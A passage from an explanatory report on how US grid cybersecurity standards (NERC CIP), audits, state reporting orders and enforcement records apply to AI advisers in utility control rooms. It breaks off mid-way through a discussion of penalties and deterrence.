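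NERC scored each risk from 1 to 5 on likelihood, impact and existing mitigation. It combined the likelihood and impact scores, then reduced the result according to how good the existing controls were.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Mitigation | Computed score | Final rank of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 4.00 | 4.67 | 2.57 | 10.3 | 1 |
| Cloud compromise | 3.75 | 4.00 | 2.57 | 8.3 | 6 |
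| Insufficient low-impact security | 3.75 | 3.33 | 2.29 | 7.4 | 12 |
| Attacks on AI tools | 2.25 | 3.33 | 2.29 | 4.5 | 21 |
| Regulatory lag | 1.50 | 3.33 | 2.29 | 3.0 | 22 |

Attacks on AI tools have exactly the same impact and mitigation scores as insufficient low-impact security. The nine places between them therefore come almost entirely from likelihood. (The final ranks also take account of the industry survey, which placed AI slightly higher, at 18th.)

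Likelihood is the simple average of four scores: historical precedent, known attacker techniques, how easy the attack would be, and how exposed the systems are. A risk with no known precedent, which NERC's scoring guide describes as "speculative or highly novel", receives 1 for precedent. A technique that is only "hypothetical or academic" also receives 1.

These rules limit how high a new risk can score. Suppose an attack on AI tools has never happened and no real attacker has tried its technique, but it is extremely easy and every target is exposed. Its likelihood is (1 + 1 + 5 + 5) ÷ 4, or 3.0. For the three risks in the table with an impact of 3.33 and a mitigation score of 2.29, the computed score is about twice the likelihood. With the same impact and mitigation scores, the new attack would score about 6.0 and rank only 20th in NERC's final list. Two well-documented incidents could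 raise its score sharply without making the attack any easier.

Scoring this way is defensible because security teams have limited money, attackers often reuse methods that work, and anyone can invent an alarming scenario. Most documented uses of AI on the grid in 2025 were advisory, so there were few autonomous controllers to attack, and the low rank may have been right at the time. But a score based partly on the past will tend to rise only after incidents occur, while a utility has to choose safeguards before it installs the system.

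The method fits drift even less well. When a model becomes less accurate as the grid changes, there is no attacker, so there are no attack techniques or ease of attack to score. NERC's impact scale would handle drift better. It reserves the highest severity score for cases that include "silent misoperation" and false trust in the grid's stability, which fairly describes what could happen if operators believed a model's bad advice.

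NERC calls the model qualitative despite its numerical scores, and advises readers to treat the scores more as signs of high, medium or low relative risk than as precise rankings. Objective data was often missing, particularly on how widely utilities had put controls in place and how well they could respond to incidents. For rare or new risks, the team estimated impact from similar past events or conservative assumptions. The difference between 21st and 18th place therefore means little. AI's position near the bottom of both lists is better evidence of how the industry saw it in 2025.

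NERC then compared each risk with 16 possible improvements to security controls. It matched attacks on AI tools to only one, "Focused IRP Playbooks", which are detailed plans for responding to an incident. It matched supply chain attacks to almost every control. Surprisingly, NERC did not also match AI to supply chain management or configuration management, though poisoned data may come from a supplier and a utility could check a new model before installing it. An incident plan can limit the damage once someone notices the bad behaviour, but it does little to prevent that behaviour.

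None of the Roadmap's recommendations is specifically about AI. The developing risks NERC wants to keep watching include large electricity users, vehicle chargers and aggregators of small energy resources, but not AI tools. The recommendation on cloud services has the most consequences for AI.

### Changes under way

In March 2026, FERC approved several changes to the reach of the CIP standards. One of them, CIP-003-11, approved in Order 918, strengthens the basic protections for low-impact systems. The new rules cover verifying the identity of remote users, protecting their log-in information and detecting malicious communications. They are meant to guard against a coordinated attack on many small sites, and should make it harder to tamper with a model at any of them. They do not require multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to the password. NERC considers it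 one of the most effective protections and wants to develop a requirement to use it for remote access.

Order 919 updated the standards for virtualisation, in which several simulated computers share the same physical machine. The older definitions assumed that a system was a recognisable device, which was awkward for utilities that moved software between machines. The revised definitions make it clearer that a virtual computer in the control centre, including one that runs an AI model, can be in scope. The order also affects the configuration rules. It does not make a vendor's remote cloud service an ordinary part of the control centre.

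In a separate letter order, FERC (2026) changed the ratings themselves by approving CIP-002-8 and a new definition of "control center". Under this definition, a transmission owner has a control centre if it can remotely control transmission facilities at two or more locations. The change reduces the confusion over the owner's formal authority to operate those facilities. An AI adviser at such an owner may therefore be in a control centre for CIP purposes even if the company had not considered the room to be one.

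CIP-002-8 also revises the threshold between low and medium ratings for transmission control centres. Each transmission line that a centre monitors and controls earns points according to its voltage, and the threshold is a total of 6,000 points. Some local systems that mainly serve their own customers are excluded. NERC supported the threshold with a field test of 22 companies on both sides of it. None of them had a serious enough effect on the grid to justify a medium rating in a range of power-flow scenarios. The test gives some reassurance that the threshold isn't too high for the loss of a control centre, but it did not examine what would happen if many centres received the same bad advice from an AI system.

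FERC's approval does not make all these rules enforceable immediately. CIP-002-8, for example, could not take effect before July 2026, and must wait longer if the version Order 919 approved has a later effective date. The changes improve protection for more computers but leave the 15-minute test in place, so a slow forecasting error is no more likely to count than before.

Project 2023-09 covers cloud services. NERC recommended moving it from medium to high priority, partly because cloud tools can improve security and recovery. In one of the Roadmap's scenarios, a utility cancels a cloud security product while it waits for regulatory guidance, and attackers then remain unnoticed in a large company's networks for more than 200 days. Utilities are also adopting cloud systems for AI, so the project could determine whether they can use a vendor's model in real-time operations.

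The proposed "100-series" would add a separately numbered group of CIP standards for cloud use. It does not yet bind any utility. NERC plans further guidance on cloud providers only after the project's standards are complete.

Workable cloud rules would bring into scope some AI systems that utilities now keep out of real-time work. They could also encourage utilities to use those systems for more important tasks. Whether this made the grid safer would depend on what the new standards required of the model as well as the data centre.

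### New York's reporting order

State regulators can look at systems that never meet the 15-minute test, because their authority over local utilities doesn't depend on the definition of a BES Cyber Asset. On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission voted to require utilities to report on their AI use twice a year. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes this as one of the first such requirements in the country. Utilities must explain how they use AI and whether each model is conventional machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due within 60 days, by mid-November.

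The New York order covers gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The uses that prompted it include facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). Few of these would count as real-time control under CIP-002. A New York utility would probably have to report all four systems from the earlier examples if it used them, including the voltage controller on the distribution network and the model on a vendor's servers. Utilities' reports might still omit a forecast run by the regional grid operator, because the order is addressed to utilities.

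The reports could supply the inventory of AI models that CIP-002 does not require. National Grid, one of the state's large utilities, told The News International that it would provide the inventory. If several utilities reported using the same vendor's model, the commission could also spot a shared weakness that no single utility would see. The commission would still need to ask about the model's errors and what happens when an operator rejects its advice. The reports would describe how utilities use AI without testing it, and a model that its vendor updates every few weeks could change many times in the six months between reports.

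Connecticut may ask for more. On October 13, the state's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned its utility regulator to review AI use. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe* reports that they want utilities to disclose each system's purpose, level of human oversight and governing policies. The proposed review would include load forecasting, grid operations and outside vendors.

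The petitioners are concerned about inaccurate models as well as cyberattacks. They cite recent California wildfires that were ten times larger than a utility's AI forecast had predicted. A utility relying on such a forecast could send crews to the wrong place or shut off a line at the wrong time, without any intruder and perhaps hours before the harm. If the regulator agrees to the review, it could examine such failures even where the utility has no CIP duty to do so.

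## What an audit checks

Where the CIP standards apply, an auditor will eventually ask the utility to prove that it has met them. Suppose the utility has classified the control-room adviser as part of a high-impact BES Cyber System, and its Regional Entity has scheduled an audit.

### From notice to findings

How often a company faces an audit depends on what it does. NERC's Rules of Procedure require an audit at least every three years for reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities, which keep supply and demand equal in their areas. The Regional Entities set the interval for other companies according to risk, so a small generator may wait much longer. The utility in the example operates transmission lines, so it is on the three-year cycle and would normally get about three months' notice. If it installed the adviser just after its last audit, the model could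 run for almost three years before an auditor asked about it, unless the Regional Entity made a spot check.

The auditors don't examine every requirement. Each year, NERC publishes a plan listing the risks that the Regional Entities should prioritize and the requirements related to each. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*, a consultancy's account of the newest plan, lists five of these "risk elements": security, grid transformation, facility ratings, extreme weather, and communication protocols and operating instructions. NERC cites the emergence of AI as one reason to focus on security. Each Regional Entity starts from the plan and adapts it to the company being audited.

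Three of the six CIP requirements in the adviser's mapping are among the 2027 priorities: identifying systems (CIP-002 R1), managing changes (CIP-010 R1) and checking suppliers (CIP-013 R1). The other three, on need-based access (CIP-004 R4), event logs (CIP-007 R4) and recovery plans (CIP-009 R1), are not. An auditor may still check them, but could also finish an audit without checking access control, which was one of the mapping's two good matches.

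Once the scope is settled, the utility fills in an audit worksheet for each standard. The worksheet contains the text of every requirement, a space for the utility to explain how it complies, and notes on what the auditor should examine. For the CIP standards, auditors also send a spreadsheet called the Evidence Request Tool. It had reached version 10 by February 2026, according to the *Reliability & Security Oversight Update* (2026) from WECC, the Regional Entity for the western grid. Auditors first request policies and complete lists, such as every device in scope and every person with access. They then pick a sample from the lists and request detailed records on those items. The utility uploads its evidence to a protected online store, the Secure Evidence Locker.

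If the sample includes the adviser's server, the utility might have to produce a list of the software on it, the approval for each change, and the results of the security tests that followed. None of these records would have to include any of the adviser's advice.

FERC leads a few CIP audits each year with staff from NERC and the Regional Entities, and its *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) describes the method. Staff hold calls about the scope and the company's first answers, then visit the company remotely and in person. They interview technical experts, managers and the employees who do the daily compliance work, watch people demonstrate their procedures, and inspect equipment in the field. They check documents, emails and logs against one another, and for some requirements they rely on samples.

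At the end of an audit, the team refers potential violations to enforcement staff, who decide whether to seek a penalty. If the auditors find a weakness that breaks no rule, they can only recommend that the utility fix it.

### Three questions an auditor can ask

An auditor can check whether a procedure exists, whether people followed it, and whether it worked. Nearly all requirements in the CIP standards allow the first two checks, because they typically require the utility to implement a documented process. Only some allow the auditor to check whether the process worked.

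| Question | Usual evidence | When a CIP auditor can insist on an answer | What it means for the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a procedure exist? | Policies, plans, lists | Almost always | The utility has a written process for approving new versions |
| Did people follow it? | Change tickets, logs, training records, interviews | Almost always, often from a sample | Someone approved each version before it went live |
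| Did it work? | Tests, demonstrations, measured results | When the requirement sets a test or a result | The log-in controls still worked after an update |

Several CIP requirements call for tests, so the audits are not purely a check on paperwork. Utilities must test the systems that control doors and gates at important sites at least every 24 months, and they must exercise their recovery plans. They must also look for security vulnerabilities at least every 15 months, although CIP-010 lets them choose a "paper or active" assessment. A paper assessment reviews records of how the system is set up, while an active one probes the system itself. High-impact systems also need an active assessment, generally every three years.

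All these tests concern security or recovery. An auditor who saw the adviser make a bad suggestion during a site visit could mention it to the utility, but would struggle to find a CIP requirement that the suggestion violated. The utility may also be reluctant to add a test of the advice to its own CIP-010 procedure, because the auditor might then ask for the results.

FERC's *2024 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2024) includes cases in which the three questions had different answers. Some companies had a policy for protecting sensitive network diagrams, but people did not follow it. Employees could print the diagrams, and nothing ensured that they stored or destroyed the copies safely.

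Other companies had the opposite problem. They ran a main control centre with a standby server at a backup site, and left the link between the two out of their plans for protecting real-time data. FERC staff concluded that the link belonged in the plan. In some of these cases the company had already protected the link well enough, so only the plan was deficient. The number of audit findings is a poor measure of risk because such a case would count the same as an unprotected link.

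In a third case, some companies had correctly classified their advanced firewalls as access-control devices, but a risk remained. The firewalls could fail "closed", blocking all traffic. This could leave the control room unable to see the grid, and might disrupt grid operations within 15 minutes. The definition of a BES Cyber Asset did not include these devices, so FERC staff could only suggest extra protection, and a company could comply without adding it.

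### What FERC's own audits found

FERC has led CIP audits every year since fiscal 2016. It publishes the lessons without naming the companies and says only that it audited "several" each year, so readers can't tell from the reports how common a problem is across the industry. In both 2024 and 2025, staff found that most procedures met the mandatory requirements but that potential violations and security risks remained. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* describes much the same overall result in FERC's October 2026 report.

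The most persistent problem in these three reports is classification under CIP-002. In 2024, FERC staff found companies that had divided one control centre into several on paper, each below the 1,500 MW threshold for a medium rating, although they shared a building and infrastructure. In 2025, staff found that companies had left small generators on local distribution networks out of their totals. Some operators ran more than 500 of these generators, with a combined capacity above 1,700 MVA, which is enough to affect the rating. In 2026, staff found a parent company or contractor controlling plants for several registered operators from one place. Each operator had rated its own systems low impact, and nobody had calculated the total across operators.

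FERC had warned about the 2025 mistake in 2017, when it published a lesson advising companies to consider all the generation they owned, whether or not it counted as part of the bulk electric system. The repeated mistake suggests that publishing a lesson is a weak way to teach it to the rest of the industry. It doesn't show that any company ignored a finding against it, because FERC audits different companies from year to year. In 2021, FERC staff gave advice that applies directly to AI, which was to consider the misuse and degradation of a device when classifying it. A utility that considers only what happens when the adviser's server stops working could easily leave the server out of scope.

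The 2025 report also described failures involving contractors. A contractor hired to keep one company's firewall rules up to date didn't do the work, which left unnecessary routes open into and out of the network. A vendor missed the 24-month test of another company's door controls. A third company handed most of its CIP programme to an outside firm and did not check the results. The registered entity remains responsible in every case, but it can't correct a failure it hasn't noticed. Small utilities that buy finished AI products will depend on their vendors in the same way.

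The third subject in 2025 was cloud services, which FERC staff acknowledged the current standards "simply do not contemplate." A utility has to show that people with access have passed background checks, but it may be unable to confirm this for a cloud provider's employees. It also has to record a system's software and settings, which providers often hide. And a provider is unlikely to let a customer test its data centre for weaknesses. FERC staff found two companies in this position, one using a cloud service to run its physical access controls and the other using one for multi-factor authentication. Neither had a written agreement on who was responsible for what, and neither could demonstrate compliance with CIP-004 and CIP-010.

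The second company's case suggests that compliance and safety can differ. NERC rates multi-factor authentication highly, so the company may well have been safer with the service than without it. But it had entrusted its log-ins to a provider whose duties nobody had written down, and the auditors were right to object to that.

Some companies had believed vendors who advertised their services as CIP compliant. The services restricted access to buildings, as CIP-006 requires, but could not meet several other applicable standards. Other companies had used cloud services legitimately for low-impact systems, then added equipment that raised the rating to medium and found they could no longer prove compliance. A practitioner writing on Energy Central considered the cloud findings the most important part of the report, because auditors were already identifying potential violations while NERC was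 still writing the cloud rules. Cloud services were not among the main lessons in 2024 or 2026, so these findings are better evidence of a gap in the standards than of a failure repeated every year.

AI tools became a separate lesson from FERC's audits in 2026. The auditors found them increasingly common inside networks subject to the CIP standards. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* lists FERC's examples as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. FERC staff linked these tools to the CIP-004 requirements on granting, reviewing and withdrawing access, and found that companies generally controlled the tools but managed access in different ways.

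This attention is useful because an assistant that can read a utility's network diagrams could reveal them to someone who shouldn't see them. It also supports the mapping's finding that AI fits CIP best on access.

### What audits are good for, and what they cost

The best defence of audits is that they find basic work that nobody has done, such as the upkeep of the neglected firewall rules. The company had contracted out the task and presumably believed that the contractor was doing it. An intruder could have used the open routes whether or not the company had any AI. An outsider can correct such a mistake with little effort by asking to see the rules.

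Audits also force companies to keep inventories, because an auditor can't draw a sample without a list. In 2024, FERC staff found that some companies had omitted browser extensions from their software records, or had misreported programs that were installed but disabled. The omissions matter because an AI assistant can be installed as a browser extension, and a utility that records every extension is much more likely to discover one that nobody approved.

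An upcoming audit can help a security manager get funding. Replacing an old server earns no revenue, so a finance department can easily put it off for a year. The request is harder to refuse when an auditor is due in the spring and a violation could bring a penalty. But the audit does little to help fund work that auditors don't check. A manager who wants $200,000 to test the adviser's advice in simulated ice storms can't use the CIP audit as a deadline. In a tight year, money for the test might even go to the audited work instead.

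FERC (2026) estimates that this record-keeping takes 833,369 hours a year, or about $64.4 million at its assumed rate of $77.30 an hour. CIP-003, which extends to the many companies with only low-impact systems, accounts for the largest share, 384,635 hours. Nine of the standards that apply mostly to high- and medium-impact systems together take 600 hours a year at each of about 400 companies. That is 15 working weeks for one person, or $46,380 per company. Another 136,000 hours are for monitoring internal networks under CIP-015, whose first version becomes enforceable only in October 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026).

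These figures cover the work of producing and keeping information. They exclude the cost of firewalls, locks and new servers, and include no estimate of the harm avoided. Fifteen weeks is a modest amount of work for a company that runs a control centre, and it would be worthwhile if the records led staff to fix even one serious weakness. But FERC's total would be the same if staff wasted those weeks collecting screenshots of settings that were already correct.

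### Sampling devices and testing behaviour

Even for the records that it does cover, an audit can miss a good deal. Suppose a utility has 500 devices, ten of them break a rule, and the auditor picks 30 at random. The audit misses the problem completely if all ten bad devices happen to be among the 470 that the auditor did not pick. The chance of this is

(470/500) × (469/499) × … × (461/491) ≈ 0.54.

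About 54% of the time, the auditor finds nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten, the auditor would need to examine about 129 devices.

A sample of 30 is much better at detecting widespread neglect. If 50 of the 500 devices were out of compliance, the chance of missing them all would be only about 4%. An experienced auditor can improve the odds by choosing devices that seem likely to have problems, such as those at remote sites. A clean audit is therefore fairly good evidence that a utility has no widespread neglect of a rule, but weak evidence that it has no isolated lapses.

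Testing what an AI system does is a different statistical problem. Suppose the utility gives the adviser 300 independent trials and it makes no bad suggestions. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a system that rarely fails will often get through 300 trials by luck. The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the failure rate p at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

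(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.00994.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. An adviser that makes a suggestion every five minutes makes 288 a day, so a 1% failure rate would mean almost three bad suggestions daily. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the utility would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The device sample works because a device's record is stable. A server that lacks a security patch in the morning will still lack it after lunch, so the only uncertainty comes from the devices that nobody examined. An auditor with enough time could remove that uncertainty by checking all 500. The adviser's behaviour, however, depends on voltages, flows and weather in too many combinations to check completely. An auditor who includes its server in the sample of 30 has checked the server's records but has not tested the adviser's advice.

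Independent trials are harder to get than they seem. The utility could collect 300 consecutive suggestions in 25 hours, but if the weather stayed calm and demand followed its usual pattern, many of them would be nearly the same case. The calculation would still give 1%, but the utility would have much less evidence than 300 independent trials would provide.

The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the adviser will work. If ice storms make up 1% of operating time and the utility draws its 300 trials evenly from the whole year, about three trials will fall in a storm. Even if the adviser succeeds in all three, the upper bound on its failure rate during storms is 63%, so it could be wrong more often than right in the conditions where a bad suggestion does the most damage. If the test data came only from mild winters, the utility would have no direct evidence about storms.

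Another 300 trials on storms alone, with no failures, would lower that bound to about 1% too. Few utilities have had 300 ice storms, so most of the trials would have to come from a simulator. The bound would then apply to simulated storms, and someone would have to check that the simulator reproduced what ice does to real lines.

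## What the enforcement record shows

When a utility or an auditor finds a potential violation of the CIP standards, a Regional Entity decides how serious it is and whether to fine the utility. Most cases end without a fine.

### From discovery to penalty

Suppose the utility's staff install a new version of the control-room adviser without the approval that CIP-010 requires, and notice three weeks later. The utility would normally send the Regional Entity a self-report explaining the mistake and the planned fix. Companies that have shown they can catch their own mistakes may instead log minor ones and submit the log periodically. The Regional Entities find other violations through audits, spot checks, investigations and companies' periodic self-certifications.

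The Regional Entity then grades the risk to the grid as minimal, moderate or serious. The company must also carry out mitigation, which means reducing the risk, returning to compliance and preventing a repeat, according to WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026). For the unapproved update, the company might reinstall the old version, run the missing security tests on the new one and set the server to refuse any model without a recorded approval.

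The risk grade largely determines what happens next.

| Outcome | Usual risk grade | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance exception | Minimal | None |
| Find, Fix, Track and Report | Minimal or moderate | None |
| Spreadsheet Notice of Penalty, a short-form settlement | Mostly moderate | Usually modest |
| Full Notice of Penalty | Serious, or many violations together | Can reach millions of dollars |

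FERC approved Find, Fix, Track and Report in 2012 and compliance exceptions in 2015 so that enforcement staff could spend less time on small lapses. FERC and NERC check a sample of these cases every year, and their latest review found no issues, according to RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Praise Low-Risk Violation Handling* (2025). Cases still take a while to process, with WECC finishing 45% of its cases within 180 days. The Midwest Reliability Organization's enforcement director, Ward, writes in *MRO Achieves Record Efficiency in Noncompliance Processing; Realignment Set for 2026* that its backlog fell by 82% in five years but still amounts to about a year of cases.

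A company facing a fine usually settles, often without admitting or denying the violation. NERC files the settlement with FERC, which has 30 days to decide whether to review it. Congress set the maximum fine at $1 million per violation per day in 2005, and inflation adjustments had raised it to about $1.58 million by 2025. The three-week lapse with the adviser could therefore cost the utility more than $33 million, but a Regional Entity would probably treat a single harmless lapse as a compliance exception and impose no fine.

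A company's past conduct can change the size of its penalty. In a settlement quoted by Certrec, a compliance vendor, SERC gave a company credit for cooperating but increased its penalty because an earlier mitigation plan had failed to prevent the new violation.

### Violations in 2025

NERC and the Regional Entities received 863 reports of possible noncompliance in the first half of 2025, about as many as a year earlier. The figure, from NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program* (2025), includes operating and planning standards as well as CIP. Companies found nearly 80% of these problems themselves. Fewer than 10% of the cases that enforcement staff processed in those six months posed a moderate or serious risk. Over the previous five years, about 80% of completed mitigation took six months or less from the first report.

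The CIP standards account for the most violations. In 2025, five of them accounted for more than 800 cases, while the most-reported operating and planning standard accounted for 89, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). The top three in the first half of the year, all of which appear in the adviser's mapping, were CIP-007 (system security), CIP-010 (configuration changes) and CIP-004 (personnel and access).

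NERC cautions that these standards cover tasks that staff repeat very often, which creates many chances for mistakes. A company that installs 2,000 patches a year and is late with 0.5% of them has ten lapses. A company that gives its main control centre the wrong impact rating makes one mistake, but a much more dangerous one, because the stricter rules may then not apply to the centre. Similarly, if a vendor updated an AI model every week, the utility would have 52 chances a year to break CIP-010, even if every version was better than the last.

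A rise in reports is also hard to interpret. WECC's CIP self-reports have increased by 50% in four years, with notable growth in patching and physical security problems. WECC says possible causes include stronger internal controls, new versions of the standards, and compliance problems that affect several related companies. If companies are looking harder for violations, fewer may be going undiscovered.

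The high share of self-reports slightly overstates how readily companies look for violations on their own. NERC (2019) describes a company that self-reported ten CIP violations, but it had discovered them while preparing for an audit and might not have looked for them otherwise.

Enforcement staff have also begun to record why violations happen. Of the first 1,800 cases with a recorded cause, more than 40% came from ineffective preventive controls or missing or deficient procedures. A mapping could help prevent these failures by identifying the procedures an AI system needs before it is installed.

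### Grid data on an open server

On February 28, 2018, NERC filed notice of a $2.7 million penalty against an unnamed utility. A contractor had improperly copied the utility's data to its own network, where anyone could read it without a username or password. The data contained more than 30,000 records, including IP addresses and server names (SecurityWeek, *US Energy Firm Fined $2.7 Million Over Data Security Incident*). The Foundation for Resilient Societies (2018), which campaigns for stronger grid protection, told FERC that the data also included user IDs and passwords.

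The records were open to the public for 70 days in 2016. A security researcher unaffiliated with the utility found them that May and downloaded a copy, which remained on the researcher's system for another ten days. System logs also showed access from unidentified IP addresses, according to Energy Policy Update's *NERC fines utility $2.7 million for cyber breach* (2018).

NERC found that a utility had committed two serious violations of CIP-003, which then included rules on protecting sensitive information. The summary table reproduced in Secure the Grid's *FERC PFR Exhibits* (2019) lists the discovery method as "self-report" because the utility reported itself after hearing from a researcher. A violation can therefore be recorded as a self-report even when the company's own detection failed completely.

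The utility argued that the contractor had been trained on an information protection programme and had ignored it. NERC still held the utility responsible, and noted in the settlement that the utility "was not fully transparent and forthcoming" about the exposed data. The utility agreed to compliance actions in addition to the payment. E&E News, citing several sources, later identified the utility as Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E).

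This penalty is good evidence that enforcement can punish a risk before it leads to an outage. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *Data Exposure by Vendor Leads to $2.7 Million NERC Penalty for Utility* that NERC usually reserved fines of this size for disturbances in which customers lost power. The case is also a close precedent for AI vendors, and the existing rules fit AI well on this point, because a utility that sends network data to a vendor's model runs the same risk that a copy will be left unprotected.

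### The $10 million settlement

In the much broader 2019 case, NERC filed a settlement on January 25 in which a group of unnamed companies agreed to pay $10 million for 127 CIP violations (Energy Policy Update (2019)). The violations had occurred over several years, and NERC graded 13 of them serious and the rest moderate or minimal. SecurityWeek noted that E&E News and *The Wall Street Journal* had identified the violator as Duke Energy, but NERC declined to name the violator and Duke would not comment.

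Some of the individual lapses look minor. In one, according to a passage from the notice quoted in Mabee's *Duke Redux a Repeat Cybersecurity Violator Exposed*, the companies failed to withdraw eight people's physical access to a protected area within 24 hours of their employment ending. But Shockley, a former regulator, saw a "culture problem" in the violations as a whole and told E&E News that the companies' approach had been "ad hoc, informal, inconsistent, chaotic" (*Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine*).

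The settlement required more training and oversight, restructured roles, and new management and compliance tools. NERC wrote in the public filing, which Utility Dive quoted, that the companies were concentrating on patching and other key risks. These changes address the cause that Shockley described, and faster patching makes a break-in harder. Training hours and new job titles are weaker evidence of better security, because a regulator could confirm both without learning whether break-ins had become harder.

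The fine was a record for CIP, but it averaged about $79,000 per violation. Duke served more than 7 million electricity customers, so the fine came to less than $1.50 per customer.

### Secrecy about violators

At the time of these two cases, NERC published its CIP notices with the violator's name and the sensitive details blacked out. NERC's *Spreadsheet Notice of Penalty Consolidated Spreadsheet* (2019) gave categories of reasons for the redactions and set time limits of two or three years on them.

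In August 2019, the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed that NERC disclose more about CIP penalties by naming each violator, the standards it had broken and the size of its penalty, while keeping other details confidential. In September 2020, they decided instead to keep the filings confidential, and NERC no longer posts even redacted versions. The largest CIP penalty of 2024 to 2026 is therefore not public, and outsiders can't tell whether the $10 million record still stands.

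Secrecy applies only to the security rules, and NERC still names companies that violate other standards. A full notice from NERC (2022) named Duke Energy Florida as the violator, and in March 2026 RTO Insider's *PRC-023-6* (2026) reported a $175,000 settlement with Georgia Power.

The security argument is that a public notice could help an attacker choose a target. A hacker who learned that a utility was slow to install patches would know to try an old exploit there. Duke's spokesman, Dave Scanzoni, told reporters that disclosures could create physical and cybersecurity risks for the industry (CIO Dive). The danger is greatest while the weakness remains, and the 2019 settlement covered some violations that the companies were still correcting. The details are much less useful to an attacker years later, when the companies have replaced the equipment and changed the passwords, and NERC's own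 time limits in 2019 reflected this.

Redaction didn't keep the names secret for long. Besides the press reports on Duke and PG&E, a Freedom of Information Act request revealed CIP violations by PG&E, and the law firm Willkie (2019) described a $1.7 million settlement by DTE, a Michigan utility, over 36 violations.

Critics of secrecy argue that the public needs the names to find repeat offenders. Mabee, who campaigns for disclosure, compared the 2019 notice with a Duke case from 2010 and found repeat violations, though he conceded that they may not have happened at the same place. The comparison required knowing that both cases concerned Duke. In another post, *Duke Energy Notice of Penalty Docket Shut Down!* (2019), he complained that the authorities had closed the penalty case without naming the company.

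To learn whether penalties reduce risk, outside researchers would want to follow the same companies before and after a fine and compare them with similar companies that paid nothing. They can't do this with NERC's totals, which don't name companies. They also can't find out whether an AI system has contributed to a CIP violation, so one utility can't learn from another's mistake unless NERC or FERC chooses to publish an anonymous lesson. A permanent code number for each company would let researchers trace repeat violations without naming anyone, although a case involving unusual equipment might still reveal the company.

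### One incident report in 2025

The enforcement record would be easier to judge alongside a count of successful attacks. CIP-008 requires utilities to report cyber incidents, but they report very few. Under the version in force in 2018, a utility had to report an incident only if it had "compromised or disrupted one or more reliability tasks". Utilities reported no such incidents in 2015 or 2016. In *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018), FERC warned that this threshold might understate the threat and ordered NERC to require reports of attempted break-ins too.

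The broader rule took effect in January 2021 and made little difference. Utilities sent two reports that year, eight in 2022, three in 2023 and three in 2024. None of the sixteen described a "Reportable Cyber Security Incident", the formal term for an actual compromise or disruption. For 2025, NERC told FERC it had received one qualifying report, the fewest on record (RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026)).

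One possible explanation is that the security rules work. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) offers some support. In one of that year's cases, a utility received 20 alerts about failed log-ins to a medium-impact system. In another, repeated password guessing locked about 20 employees out of their accounts. In the third, a foreign computer scanned a grid control network until a firewall blocked it. None of the attackers got into a BES Cyber System. But the utilities noticed all three attacks, so we can learn little from these cases about attacks that nobody noticed.

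The threshold may still be too high. NERC studied how about 30 companies applied the new rule and concluded that it let them use subjective criteria for an "attempt to compromise". Buchanan's *CIP-008 Reporting Threshold* (2022) therefore requested a minimum definition. NERC's *Meeting Notes Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold* (2023) describes an April 2023 meeting where a WECC representative said that audits often found companies with no threshold at all. Members of the drafting team disagreed about whether a malicious email aimed at a key employee would count. One worried that a broad definition would produce too many reports, and another pointed out that a defender can't easily know what an attacker intended. Many companies told NERC that no change was needed, according to NERC's *Summary Response to Comments* (2023). The team was still working on a revision in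 March 2025.

The numbers strongly support this explanation. Roughly 400 companies have high- or medium-impact systems, so 17 reports in five years amount to about one report per company every 118 years. Password guessing and network scans are far too common for 17 reports to cover every attempt.

A third explanation is that utilities miss some intrusions. At the same meeting, an engineer from the utility Ameren said that an intruder already inside a network would move "low and slow" to avoid detection. Failed log-ins and port scans are easier to detect. The rule on monitoring internal networks is not yet enforceable, so some utilities may have no good way to detect an intruder who gets past the perimeter.

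The count of zero reported compromises from 2021 to 2024 is reassuring only if utilities are known to detect and report most compromises. If they report nine out of ten, the chance of no reports after three compromises would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If they report only one in ten, the chance of no reports even after 30 compromises would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

Finally, serious attacks on the North American grid may be rare, since few groups have both the skill and a reason to cause a blackout. Attacks on power systems do happen elsewhere, though. In early 2026, RTO Insider's *cybersecurity* (2026) carried reports from the security firm Dragos that cyber threats had risen worldwide in 2025 and that attackers had struck Poland's grid that December.

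These explanations can all be partly true, and better data could help separate them.

| Explanation | Useful data | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules work | Break-ins at similar systems under strict and light CIP rules, with equally good monitoring | Fewer successful break-ins under the strict rules, despite as many attempts |
| The threshold is high | Security logs from many utilities, judged by one definition | Many attempts that met the definition but went unreported |
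| Intrusions go unseen | Independent searches of utility networks for hidden intruders | Intruders that the utilities had missed |
| Attacks are rare | Attempts recorded by decoy systems and outside sensors | Few serious attempts, even where detection is good |

On present evidence, the high threshold is the best explanation for the small number of reported attempts. It can't by itself explain why utilities have reported no compromises, since CIP-008 has long required them to report those. The reason could be good security, poor detection or a lack of capable attackers, and the reports don't show how much each contributes.

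CIP-008 does not require a utility to report bad advice from the control-room adviser, and even a perfect count of cyber incidents would leave that advice out.

### When a penalty deters

A company that cared only about money would obey a rule if breaking it cost more than obeying it. If p is the chance that the regulator detects a violation, F is the penalty and C is the cost of compliance, the condition for deterrence is

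p × F > C.

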